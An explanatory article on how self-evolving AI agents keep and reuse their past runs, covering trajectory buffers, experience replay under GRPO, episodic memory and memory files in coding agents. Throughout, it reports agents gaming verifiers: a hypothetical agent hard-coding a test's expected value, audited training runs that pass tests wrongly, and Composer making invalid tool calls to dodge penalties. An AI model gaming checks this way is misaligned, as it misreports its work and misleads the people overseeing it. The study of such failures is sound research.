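# How self-evolving agents store and learn from their past: trajectory buffers, episodic memory, skill libraries, task pools and archives

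## What a self-evolving agent keeps from its past

A self-evolving agent is an AI agent that changes its weights, memory, tools or code based on its own earlier runs. A coding agent might keep notes on the bugs it fixed last week and look them up today. Another might train on the same notes to update its weights. Both need a history store, which is any record of past runs that persists and influences later behaviour.

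The literature repeatedly describes five kinds of store for an agent's history: buffers of raw runs for training, memories that the agent searches, libraries of procedures, pools of practice tasks, and archives of earlier agent versions. Their contents can overlap a good deal, but they differ in how a record gets back into the agent, and many of their characteristic failures depend on this difference.

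### The agent and its loop

Self-evolving agents run on large language models, neural networks that predict how a text continues. Training sets the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) points out that these models are stateless, meaning that nothing carries over from one call to the next. On each call, the model has only its weights and the text in its context window, the limited span it can take in at once.

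An agent wraps this model in ordinary software. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*, call the software a harness and count in it the tools, the context, the memory, the skills and the code that coordinates them. The harness puts the task in front of the model, the model asks for an action such as opening a file or running a command, and the harness carries it out and adds the result to the context. Then the cycle repeats. The full record of one such run is a trajectory, or rollout. Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, write it as an ordered list of observations and actions:

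$$\tau = \langle (o_1, a_1), \dots, (o_T, a_T) \rangle$$

Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, count the model's written reasoning among the actions, along with its tool calls.

A run ends with a judgement from a verifier, which may be a test suite, a second model that grades the work, or a person. The judgement may be text, such as a list of complaints, or a number. The number is called a reward in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains a system by trial and error. In coding tasks, the reward is often 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail, but passing the tests doesn't necessarily mean the agent did the task.

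The last step is the update. Gao and colleagues write an agent system as $\Pi = (\Gamma, \{\psi_i\}, \{C_i\}, \{W_i\})$. Here $\Gamma$ is the architecture, meaning the order in which the system's parts run and how they connect. Each part $i$ has a model $\psi_i$, a context $C_i$ made up of its prompt and memory, and a set of tools $W_i$. A self-evolving strategy is then a function $f$ from the old components, the trajectory $\tau$ and the feedback $r$ to new components:

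$$f(\Pi, \tau, r) = \Pi' = (\Gamma', \{\psi_i'\}, \{C_i'\}, \{W_i'\})$$

Over a sequence of tasks this gives $\Pi_{j+1} = f(\Pi_j, \tau_j, r_j)$. The designer wants the $f$ that maximises the summed utility $\sum_j U(\Pi_j, \mathcal{T}_j)$, where $U$ scores the agent on task $\mathcal{T}_j$. Because the sum covers the whole sequence, an update that lowers the next score can still be worth making. Gao and colleagues also allow $U$ to be derived from the same feedback $r$ that drives the update, in which case every mistake the verifier makes also affects the objective.

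The function $f$ combines several decisions. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) breaks the loop into running the task, collecting feedback, proposing candidate updates, selecting one or none, and committing the selected update. Zhou and colleagues describe a similar sequence, but their feedback is on the candidate change: the system proposes a revised agent, assesses it, and then decides whether to keep it. Checking whether a run succeeded is different from checking whether a change to the agent is good, and a method can do the first without the second. Zhou and colleagues give two examples that commit new entries without a separate performance test: ACE, which maintains a playbook of strategies, and A-MEM, which keeps linked notes.

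The formula also includes only the current agent, not earlier versions. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead uses an update operator that takes the whole series of past configurations, $\mathcal{A}_{1:t}$, as input. This matters for systems that return to an old version and branch from it, because under the simpler formula that version is lost unless $\Pi$ contains a copy.

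An agent that reads an error message and tries again has adapted, but Ren and colleagues do not count this as self-evolution, because the system discards that temporary state when the task ends. Gao and colleagues require an update to depend on the agent's experience and have a lasting effect on how it acts, and they require the system to be able to explore or start learning by itself. Chen and colleagues exclude systems that only look things up in a fixed collection of documents. Autonomy is the most loosely applied of these requirements. Gao and colleagues concede that evolution without human involvement is still an aspiration, and they include early methods that fall well short of it.

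### Frozen weights, trained weights and search

A past run can influence the model by two routes. The first is through its weights. In a gradient step, a training algorithm calculates which small change to each weight would make the rewarded behaviour more probable, then adjusts the weights accordingly. Afterwards the agent no longer needs the record of the run, and the change is present on every later task, including unrelated ones.

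The other route keeps the weights frozen and passes what the agent has learned through the context window. *Agent Plasticity* (2026) is an unusually clean example. Its agent has a fixed language model $M$ and an inventory $I_t$ of Python tools, written strategies and textual memory. Each episode starts with an empty context and no temporary files from earlier episodes, so any lasting improvement must be in the inventory. After training episodes, the same model reflects on the evidence $\mathcal{E}_t^{\text{train}}$ (trajectories, outcomes, errors) and proposes a new inventory, $I_{t+1} = U_M(I_t, \mathcal{E}_t^{\text{train}})$. Proposals must first pass structural and executable checks, which catch problems such as malformed output or illegal imports. The paper includes failed attempts in the learning cost.

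Researchers disagree about how much it matters whether an agent stores what it learns in its weights or outside them. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) treats this choice as the difference between learning and looking things up. It argues that a skill or rule in the context may well generalise, but the agent loses the ability if the external file is removed. That seems right, though an engineer may see the removable file as an advantage. Ren and colleagues describe changes outside the weights as faster and easier to reverse, and changes to the weights as slower, costlier and more stable. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds that a weight update can distort or overwrite what the model knew before.

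An agent with frozen weights and a limited context window has to choose which records to read, usually by similarity search. An embedding model turns a piece of text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with related meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, $\text{sim}(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$, which is 1 when they point the same way. Huang and colleagues describe the standard procedure, which is to embed every stored item, embed the current query with the same model, find the $k$ nearest items and paste them into the prompt. A report that a calendar crashes on 29 February can thus retrieve an old run about leap years, although the two share hardly any words.

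The score measures only relatedness, so a wrong record on the right subject ranks as high as a correct one. Luo and colleagues note that outdated knowledge can also score as highly relevant, and that it often fails without any outward sign.

### Five stores, three questions

Three facts are enough to classify a store: what one entry holds, what operation reads it, and which part of the agent changes as a result.

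| Store | One entry holds | What reads it | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory buffer | A raw trajectory, usually with its reward | A gradient step on a batch of entries | The model's weights |
| Episodic memory | A past run, whole or condensed | Similarity search, which copies the entry into the context | The text the model sees on this task |
| Skill library | A saved procedure, as code or written instructions | The agent loads the procedure and follows or executes it | The tools and instructions at the agent's disposal |
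| Task pool | A practice task, often built from a failure | A curriculum, the rule that chooses the next task | What the agent practises, and through that its weights or its other stores |
| Archive | An earlier agent version with its score and its parent | A selection rule, which chooses a parent to modify | The code or other design of the next version |

A trajectory buffer and an episodic memory can contain exactly the same files, but agents use them differently. Gao and colleagues contrast the replay buffers of lifelong learning (the study of models that learn one task after another), which hold past examples for computing gradients during training, with an agent's runtime context, which guides its actions directly without changing the parameters. One store can serve both purposes. For example, Sumers and colleagues cite XTX, a game-playing agent that keeps high-scoring trajectories in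 an episodic memory and periodically fine-tunes a small language model on them.

Unlike the other stores, a task pool need not contain any solutions. It affects the agent only by determining which tasks it gets next. An archive also differs from the other stores, because each entry is a complete agent, or at least a complete candidate, that can run again. Zhou and colleagues classify systems by how new versions descend from old ones. Some systems always revise the latest version, which produces a single chain. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits its own program, selects a parent from its archive, so its versions form a tree. Other systems combine material from several lineages.

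Chen and colleagues use an example to show why the reading operation matters so much: an instruction to pick the fastest option for a certain user even at a higher price. On a web page, this instruction is an untrusted claim. The same words personalise the agent's answers when saved as a preference, become a decision rule when used as a parameter in a skill, and can cause the agent to spend money when copied into the arguments of a purchasing tool. The researchers conclude that permission to store something should never also count as permission to act on it.

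### Other ways of dividing the field

The best-known alternative comes from psychology. Drawing partly on Soar, an older architecture for rule-based agents, Sumers and colleagues divide an agent's memory into four kinds. Working memory holds what the agent needs for the current decision. Episodic memory holds past experience, semantic memory holds facts about the world and the agent itself, and procedural memory holds know-how, which for a language agent means its code and its model's weights. Sumers and colleagues define learning as writing to any of the last three kinds, which are long-term.

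Two of the five stores fit the scheme well. Episodic memory keeps its name, and a skill library is procedural memory. A trajectory buffer fits awkwardly because its contents are episodic, but reading it changes procedural memory. Task pools and archives have no obvious place, perhaps because the scheme is modelled on people, who don't, for example, keep a scored collection of their earlier selves to restart from.

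*The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) accepts that the four-part scheme has become the standard reference, but objects that the scheme treats facts and experiences the same way once they are in long-term memory. The paper argues that a fact should stay until better evidence replaces it, while the memory that a user corrected the agent yesterday should fade unless it becomes a habit. The labels alone do not determine when to update or delete an entry.

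Sumers and colleagues warned that writing to procedural memory is much riskier than writing to other kinds of memory, because new code can introduce bugs or let an agent subvert its designers' intentions. In 2023 they knew of no language agent that learned new procedures for learning or decision-making. By October 2026 Zhou and colleagues could list Hyperagents, in which even the component that proposes improvements can be modified.

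Recent surveys mostly sort methods by the component they change. Gao and colleagues use model, context, tools and architecture. Ren and colleagues separate the model from its scaffold, their word for the harness, and then sort changes to the scaffold by whether they affect prompts, memory, tools or the whole. *ENGRAM* (2026) sorts methods more coarsely, into those that update the weights, those that rely on external memory and those that do both. Sorting by component is a sensible way to compare methods, but it can group quite different designs together. Zhou and colleagues observe that two methods may both revise an agent's code and still differ in who proposes the changes, how they reuse earlier versions and what feedback is used to decide which changes to keep. A task pool is also hard to place, because it changes no component directly. Sorting by store is more useful for finding where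 a particular bad record sits and how it could affect the agent again.

*Experience Compression Spectrum* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead places memory, skills and rules on a single scale, ranked by how far each compresses the original trace: 5 to 20 times for episodic memory, 50 to 500 times for skills, and 1,000 times or more for rules. At those ratios, a trace of 10,000 words would become a memory of 500 to 2,000 words, a skill of 20 to 200, or a rule of ten words at most. More compressed entries are easier to transfer to new tasks but less specific about any of them. Each of the more than 20 systems the paper maps works at a fixed level of compression. Among 1,136 references in 22 primary papers, fewer than 1% crossed between the work on memory and the work on skills, so the two groups have been solving some of the same problems separately.

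These categories overlap. In *Explore, Execute, Evolve* (2026), a method for embodied agents, a single skill contains written guidance, reusable code, summaries of failures and full trajectories, so it is both a library entry and an episodic record. *SimSkill* (2026), an agent for traffic simulation, runs a curriculum, logs every attempt in episodic memory, and also keeps semantic and procedural memory. Ren and colleagues go further and hold that the same skill can be stored in a tool, a prompt, a memory entry, the weights or the control code. For systems like these, the three questions apply separately each time an entry is read, because the same file may be used for a gradient step one time and in a prompt the next.

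### A task passed the wrong way

An invented example helps compare the stores. A coding agent must repair an online shop's function that computes shipping cost from a parcel's weight and destination zone. An automatic verifier runs a single test, which checks that a 3 kg parcel to zone 2 costs 14.50. The agent rewrites the formula and gets 14.20. It looks for a missing surcharge, changes the rounding and gets 14.35. After several more attempts, it adds a line at the top of the function that returns 14.50 whenever the weight is 3 and the zone is 2, and leaves the faulty formula underneath.

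Programmers call this hard-coding the answer. The checker runs its test, gets 14.50 and accepts. The function still gives wrong prices for other parcels, so this is a false success, a run that the verifier accepts although the agent did not do the task correctly. In the notation of Gao and colleagues, $r = 1$, the same value as for a correct repair. The only evidence of the shortcut is in $\tau$, which contains the one added line and the failed attempts before it.

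## Trajectory buffers and training on stored runs

Suppose the coding agent's developers use its own runs to train its model. The shipping-cost run, with its hard-coded 14.50 and its reward of 1, goes into a trajectory buffer, and the training algorithm later draws it in a batch. By the next task, the model is slightly more likely to write certain tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model produces one at a time, but the agent reads no text from that run.

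### What one entry holds

*Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) stores one complete episode per entry: the prompt, every turn the model wrote, and every observation returned, such as the output of a test. Each entry also includes the reward, the training step at which the episode ran, a priority that helps decide how often to reuse it, and the log-probability of the model's output under the weights that produced it.

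The software has to save those log-probabilities during the run, because training soon changes the weights and the log-probabilities can't be recomputed without a copy of the old weights. For the shipping task, the entry would contain the faulty function, each edit, the test outputs 14.20, 14.35 and 14.50, and a single reward for the whole run, but it would not record that the reward came from one added line.

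A rule for leaving runs out of the data can also distort training. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes an example from Cursor, which makes a code editor and trains its coding model Composer on sessions with real users. The pipeline originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer therefore learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by keeping the invalid calls as negative examples.

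### From sampled runs to a gradient step

In reinforcement learning, the model is called a policy, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ answers prompt $x$ with response $y$. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) surveys a formulation in which each token is one action and the reward usually arrives only at the end. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so an algorithm can calculate its gradient, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, which is the direction in which to move the weights to make that response more probable. A policy-gradient method multiplies this gradient by a number that measures how good the run was, and averages over many runs.

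Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, gets that number by comparing several attempts at the same task. Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, set it out as follows. The current model produces a group of $G$ runs $o_1, \dots, o_G$ on one prompt $q$, and a verifier gives each a reward $r_i$. Each run's advantage is its reward relative to the group:

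$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the group's mean reward and standard deviation, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Leaving aside a limit on the size of the change, the update moves the weights along

$$g = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)$$

Suppose the model makes eight separate runs on the shipping task. In seven it tries to repair the formula and fails the test, and in the eighth it hard-codes 14.50 and passes. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation 0.33, so the hard-coded run gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each of the others about −0.38. The update makes every token of the eighth run more probable, including the exploratory edits that contributed nothing, and makes the seven attempted repairs less probable. If four of the eight runs had passed, each pass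 would have had an advantage of only +1. The rarer a success is, the more weight it gets, and on a task that the model cannot yet do, the only success in a group may be a false one.

After the update, standard GRPO discards all eight runs. The formula for $g$ estimates an average over runs from the current model, and the update has changed that model. The advantages are also out of date because they depend on how often the old model succeeded, and Yoo and colleagues point out that refreshing them requires generating the whole group again. Training is on-policy if it uses only the current model's runs and off-policy otherwise. Yang and colleagues find that some families of off-policy methods that are well established elsewhere in reinforcement learning remain largely unexplored for language models.

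Discarding runs wastes the time and compute used to produce them. Ma and colleagues give the example of a search agent that trains on 128 prompts at a time, with eight runs per prompt and up to five searches per run, so one round of training can require 5,120 searches. They say that producing runs takes over 70% of training time in many cases, and *ReFlow* (Tian, Su and colleagues, 2026) puts the share at around 80%. *Efficient RL Training for LLMs with Experience Replay* concludes that strictly on-policy training is suboptimal when runs take this much compute to generate.

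### Correcting for a model that has changed

The textbook way to reuse an old run is to reweight it. If $\pi_\mu$ is the model that produced run $y$ and $\pi_\theta$ is the current one, the importance ratio is

$$\rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_\mu(y \mid x)} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_\mu(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. A run that the current model would produce twice as often as the old one counts double, and a run that it would produce half as often counts half. With enough samples the reweighted average equals the on-policy one.

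This method fails on long runs. If the current model gives each token 1% more probability than the old model did, the per-token ratios of 1.01 multiply to $1.01^{1000} \approx 21{,}000$ over 1,000 tokens. If it gives each token 1% less, the product is about 0.00004. Real runs contain ratios both above and below 1, which partly cancel, but the spread of the resulting weights still grows with run length. If one run in a batch has a weight of 21,000 and the others have weights near 1 or 0, the gradient comes almost entirely from that run.

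A standard measure of this waste is the effective sample size, the number of fresh runs that $n$ reweighted runs are worth. Ma and colleagues derive a bound on it from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{n}{1 + \text{Var}[\rho]} \le n \, e^{-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_\mu)}$$

Even a small divergence of 0.005 per token adds up to 5 over 1,000 tokens, and 64 stored runs are then worth at most 0.43 of one fresh run.

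Most implementations give up the exact correction and weight each token's gradient by that token's own ratio instead of the full product, according to *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026). This keeps the weights moderate, but the gradient is only approximate because the current model might never have reached that point in the run. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) proposes multiplying the ratios up to and including the current token. It leaves out later ratios because they don't affect whether the model would have reached that token. The product is still long for the last tokens of a long run. Trainers also clip the ratio. In the set-up of Yoo and colleagues, a token contributes no further gradient once its ratio leaves the range from 0.8 to 1.28 in the direction the update favours.

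Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026) show in *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* that these compromises can fail badly. They trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on maths problems and archived every batch of runs. Then they started again from the same base model and repeated the updates on the same batches in the same order. Exact arithmetic would have reproduced the original training, but small numerical differences arose. The copy's accuracy rose at first, then fell to nearly zero by step 100. When the importance ratio on each token was truncated, the copy's accuracy kept pace with the original's until roughly step 600, then dropped sharply.

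Their explanation concerns the baseline, the average reward that the algorithm subtracts (GRPO's $\mu$). Write $\hat\pi$ for the copy, $\pi_t$ for the model that produced the batch, and $\pi_t^+$ for that model's successful answers alone. Apart from a positive scale factor, the replayed update climbs

$$-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_t^+ \,\|\, \hat\pi) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_t \,\|\, \hat\pi)$$

The first term moves the copy towards the successful answers. The second, which comes from the baseline, pushes it away from the model that produced the data. This second term has no gradient when the two models are identical, but once they differ slightly, each update can widen the gap, which makes the next push stronger.

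### Prioritised replay and age decay

Experience replay, the reuse of stored runs, dates from work by Long-Ji Lin in 1992. It became popular through DQN, a system described in *Nature* in 2015 that learned to play Atari games. DQN learned to estimate the value of each move, and the result of a move on a given screen does not depend on which version of the player made it. Old runs therefore stay valid for DQN in a way that they do not for GRPO. Some later methods also relabel a failed run with a goal that it did reach.

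Prioritised experience replay, which Tom Schaul and colleagues introduced in the following years, draws the more instructive entries more often. Entry $i$ has a priority $p_i$, and the chance of drawing it is

$$P(i) = \frac{p_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_k p_k^{\alpha}}$$

With $\alpha = 0$ every entry is equally likely to be drawn, and with $\alpha = 1$ the chance is proportional to priority. In the original version, $p_i$ is the size of the gap between the predicted and observed outcomes. Uneven drawing biases the training, so the method gives each drawn entry the weight $w_i = (1/(N P(i)))^{\beta}$, divided by the largest weight, where $N$ is the number of entries and $\beta$ sets the strength of the correction. This weight corrects for how often the sampler picks an entry, but not for the change in the model, which $\rho$ corrects.

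For language models, Ma and colleagues found that prioritised replay usually did worse than no replay at all, and they blame stale priorities. A run gets a high priority when it enters the buffer, the model moves on, and the sampler keeps drawing the run long after it has stopped being useful. Their method, FreshPER, multiplies the priority by a factor that shrinks with age:

$$p_i = p_i^{\text{base}} \cdot e^{-\Delta_i/\kappa}$$

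Here $\Delta_i$ is the number of training steps since the run and $\kappa$ is a constant that the developer chooses. The exponential form follows from the bound on effective sample size if the divergence between the models grows steadily with each step. The researchers present this argument as a heuristic. At their default of $\kappa = 500$, the priority halves about every 347 steps. When the buffer reaches its capacity of 50,000 runs, it evicts the entry with the lowest current priority, usually an old run that never had a high priority.

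The base priority in their experiments is the size of the reward plus a tiny constant. With the usual coding reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, that rule would replay passes almost exclusively. The hard-coded shipping run would enter the buffer with the same priority as a correct repair and remain available for replay for hundreds of steps. Without replay, it would influence only one update.

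### Three replay experiments from 2026

Ma and colleagues compared FreshPER with ordinary prioritised replay and with REINFORCE++, an on-policy algorithm that uses no replay. They used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion weights. The results below are the best score each method reached during training.

| Task | Weights (billions) | No replay | Prioritised replay | With age decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
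| Answering factual questions by search (success rate) | 7 | 0.508 | 0.336 | 0.742 |
| AIME competition maths (success rate) | 7 | 0.205 | 0.168 | 0.242 |
| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle (score from −1 to 3) | 0.5 | 0.493 | −0.907 | 2.304 |
| FrozenLake, navigation from images (success rate) | 3 | 0.270 | 0.250 | 0.630 |
| Geometry questions with diagrams (success rate) | 3 | 0.475 | 0.447 | 0.481 |

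Unlike the baseline, both replay methods made extra updates on stored runs. These updates alone cannot explain the gains, because prioritised replay without age decay also made them and did worse than the baseline. The largest improvements came on tasks where on-policy training struggled or collapsed, but replay helped little on a simple navigation task and on school maths that the model could already do. The constant $\kappa$ also needs tuning. On Sokoban the best score fell from 2.30 at $\kappa = 500$ to 1.50 at 1,000 and −0.90 at 1,500, while on a text version of FrozenLake 1,000 worked best and 500 worst.

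Yoo and colleagues changed GRPO to store and replay single runs, whereas earlier methods mostly stored a prompt's whole group of runs as one entry. Each run's priority is the size of its advantage, $|A_i|$. Each batch keeps all its fresh runs and adds half as many from the buffer, which deletes any run more than 10 training steps old. They trained Qwen3 base models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on maths problems. Average accuracy over five benchmarks was 0.61, 0.60 and 1.66 percentage points higher than with plain GRPO. Two simpler replay schemes gave no consistent gain, and at 4 billion weights they scored 0.83 and 1.82 points below GRPO.

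The 1.66-point difference is smaller than the standard deviation across random seeds at that size, which was 2.25 for the new method over three seeds, around an average of 29.43. The ablations, mostly single runs, agree that replaying older runs lowers accuracy. Raising the age limit from 10 steps to 60 reduced accuracy at 1.7 billion weights from 16.58 to 15.28, below GRPO's 15.75. Training stopped at 200 steps, and a single run at 8 billion weights showed no gain. Yoo and colleagues acknowledge that their gradient is biased, because replayed runs keep their old advantages and the method does not correct for uneven sampling.

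ReFlow, Tian and colleagues' system, uses replay to keep expensive processors busy. When fresh runs arrive too slowly to fill a batch, the trainer fills up to half of it with runs it has already used, giving them half the weight in the loss. If all runs would otherwise count equally, replayed runs account for at most a third of the update. The trainer reuses only runs from the latest model or the one immediately before it. On up to 128 graphics processors, ReFlow trained Qwen3 models of 4 to 32 billion parameters on maths problems, competitive programming and maths with a code tool. It processed between 1.07 and 2.06 times as many tokens per second as the baselines, one synchronous system and two that generate and train in parallel, but this measure includes replayed tokens. The plots of reward against clock time are better evidence of a real saving, and they show the 8-billion-parameter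 model reaching a similar reward substantially earlier with ReFlow. When Tian and colleagues instead reused a fixed share of the previous step's runs, learning slowed and the final result was worse.

The three studies keep runs for very different lengths of time, from one model version in ReFlow to a half-life of 347 steps in FreshPER. Their models, learning algorithms and tasks all differ, so it's hard to infer how long stored runs stay useful in general. All three find that unrestricted replay hurts. *Headroom-Drift Replay* (2026) separates two reasons for this, scoring how much the model could still learn from a group of runs and how far the group has drifted from the model's current behaviour. *ExGRPO* ranks stored runs by correctness and by entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model was, and reports average gains over on-policy training of 3.5 points on maths and 7.6 on general benchmarks.

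### Training on successes alone

A simpler way to use stored runs is to fine-tune the model on a filtered set of them, without computing advantages or ratios. STaR (Zelikman et al., 2022) had a model write out its reasoning on questions with known answers, kept the reasoning that led to the right answer, fine-tuned the model on it, and repeated the cycle. *TrajEvolve* (2026) classifies the later methods ReST, ReST-EM and RAFT as further examples of this cycle of collecting, filtering and retraining.

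Newer systems also reuse stored successful runs in reinforcement learning. *RLEP* (2025) keeps verified successes from an earlier round of training and adds a few to each group of fresh runs before computing advantages. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) describes a first-in, first-out buffer of tool-calling responses from successful runs. Only the tokens of the tool call count towards the training signal, so the model relearns the call without being trained to imitate the reasoning around it.

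Sheng and colleagues found that even the filter may be unnecessary. They took the archive on which their attempt to repeat the reinforcement learning had failed, and trained the base model to make every archived answer more probable, right or wrong. With one update per batch, in the original order, the model stayed within 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points of the original learning curve on four benchmarks. This training pulls the copy towards the model that wrote the answers, so small differences between them shrink, whereas the earlier method enlarged them. When they trained on the batches in reverse order, accuracy on a standard maths test rose from about 57% to 70% within 100 updates, then fell back to about 57% as the model reached earlier batches. They conclude that much of the computing in reinforcement learning goes into discovering better behaviour, and that a model can copy the behaviour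 with little computing once samples of it exist. Presumably a model could also copy bad behaviour with little computing.

### What a false success does to the weights

Real training data contains runs like the shipping-cost one. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, examined the 5,016 runs used to fine-tune SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding agent. Each run was included because its code change had passed the task's tests. Rajan tested 873 changes that differed from the reference repair, and 169 of them (19.4%) behaved differently from it on a case that the task description covered. Many of these differences were harmless, such as a change in ordering. An AI reviewer judged 60 of the 873 changes (6.9%) to be wrong. This share ranged from 6.4% to 10.5% across reviews, none of which used human labels. One wrong change skipped the exact path that the test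 checked. Another identified the test's random number generator and returned answers from a table.

Selecting runs by success can increase the proportion of runs in a buffer that use shortcuts. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) analyzed coding runs and found that the agent looked up existing solution material in 4.32% of them. Those runs passed 72.34% of the time, well above the baseline, so they make up a larger share of passing runs than of all runs.

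Researchers disagree about how training on such runs affects a model. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two accounts. In the first, the model mostly inherits its errors. For example, a comparison of leaky and hardened test suites suggests that the base model already produced the wrong programs that appear after training. In the second, reinforcement learning amplifies reward hacking, the pursuit of reward through flaws in the verifier, even when there is only a trace of contamination. Differences between the flaws may explain part of the disagreement. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of such experiments, holds that a model can exploit a flaw only if it can reach the flaw's trigger. When a verifier wrongly rewarded the word "python", the share of problems the model solved in one attempt fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. A flaw that earned a reward only half the time went unexploited.

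The synthesis also covers six models that first learned from example runs, 1.2% of which contained hacking. Two began to hack within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and the other four hacked little or not at all. A small share of false successes in a buffer can therefore be enough to lead a model to hack.

A model that learned only to return 14.50 would do little damage, because that number is useless on any other task. A model could also learn the more general habit of reading the expected value from a failing test and writing a special case for it, which works wherever the tests cover few cases. *Wrong the Same Way* tests something close to this distinction with 64 prompts that each accept one wrong answer. The researchers vary how many prompts share the same wrong answer while keeping the rate of false acceptance fixed, and find that sharing can suppress or amplify hacking.

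GRPO also cannot unlearn a habit that appears in every run. If all eight runs on the shipping task hard-code the answer, all eight rewards are 1, so every advantage is zero and the task provides no gradient. A developer who looked only at the pass rate would think the agent had mastered the task.

### Deleting a run after training

Training on a run changes the weights but leaves no separate record of the run in them, and later gradient steps change the same weights again. A developer who discovers the false success can delete it from the buffer to prevent further replay, but the updates it has already caused remain. The dependable way to remove them is to return to a copy of the weights from before the algorithm first trained on the run and train again without it, which discards everything the model has learned since.

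Even this works only if the later runs are removed too. Sheng and colleagues trained the base model on only the last of 1,000 batches from a training run on logic puzzles, and its gap to the fully trained model shrank from 71.9 percentage points to 0.9. A smaller model trained on school maths needed the last 50 batches to bring the gap down to 0.9 points. Late runs thus carry much of what the model learned from early ones. If the hard-coding habit had spread before anyone noticed the shipping run, a buffer without that run could still teach the habit through runs on unrelated tasks.

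## Episodic memory and retrieval by similarity

Removing a bad run is much easier when the agent's weights are frozen. If the shipping-cost run exists only as a record in episodic memory, a developer can delete the record, and the agent will not read it again. Until then, the agent may retrieve it into the model's context whenever a similar task comes up.

### Reflexion and its short memory

*Reflexion* (2023) is an early design in which an agent learns from text instead of weight updates. An Actor model produces text and actions, an Evaluator scores the result, and a Self-Reflection model writes feedback for the next attempt. The Actor's prompt includes its current run (short-term memory) and the reflections from earlier attempts (long-term memory). On the shipping task, the Evaluator would give the 14.20 attempt a score of 0. The Self-Reflection model might then write that the formula leaves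 out a surcharge, and that sentence would be in the prompt at the start of the next attempt.

The version of Reflexion in *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) keeps at most three reflections and drops the oldest when a fourth arrives, so its memory is small enough to use without search.

An agent that keeps hundreds of runs has to choose which ones to retrieve. *MemEvolve* (2025) rebuilds twelve memory systems from 2023 to 2025 in one framework with four operations: encoding an experience, storing it, retrieving it, and managing the store, for example by merging or pruning entries. Seven of the twelve retrieve only by semantic search, which compares embeddings. Six of those seven have no management step, so they keep everything they store.

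### From a past run to a prompt

The clearest study of these operations is by Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*. They write a memory of $N$ records as

$$\mathcal{D} = \{(q_1, e_1), \dots, (q_N, e_N)\}$$

where $q_i$ is a task and $e_i$ is what the agent did about it. For a new task $q$, the software compares $q$ with every stored $q_i$, takes the $K$ closest pairs and shows them to the model as worked examples.

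The solutions $e_i$ play no part in the search, so a hard-coded repair ranks as high as a correct one.

Similarity can be computed from numbers instead of text. One agent in the study drives a car, and its software compares numerical descriptions of the vehicle's state. Another inspects network traffic, and its software compares features such as packet rates. The difference between two values $a$ and $b$ of a feature is $|a-b|/\max(|a|,|b|)$, so rates of 100 and 80 packets per second differ by 0.2. The software averages these differences over all features.

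Most systems put the retrieved records straight into the prompt. *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents* (2026) observes that these systems generally do not test whether the old actions and assumptions still hold for the current task. The model has to determine this while solving the task.

### Memory files in shipped products

The commercial coding agents Claude Code and Codex keep their memory in text files. According to Anthropic's documentation, the model in Claude Code writes notes to itself in a directory for each project. The notes cover the user's role and preferences, the user's corrections, approaches the user confirmed, current project decisions, and places to look for outside information. The model is supposed to skip anything it can work out from the code, including debugging fixes.

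At the start of a session, Claude Code loads only an index file for these notes, up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, whichever comes first. The details are in separate topic files, which the model opens when it needs them. The model chooses a file by judging its one-line index entry, whereas a similarity search would use a cosine score. If the index grows too long, the software prompts the model to shorten it, because the next session won't load anything past the limit.

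Notes remain until the user or the model edits or deletes them, but Claude Code deletes old session transcripts after a set period, so a note can outlast the only full record of the run that produced it. Anthropic offers developers who build their own agents a memory tool with commands to insert, replace, rename and delete text or files, and adds an instruction to the prompt telling the model to keep the contents up to date. Pruning depends on the model noticing outdated content.

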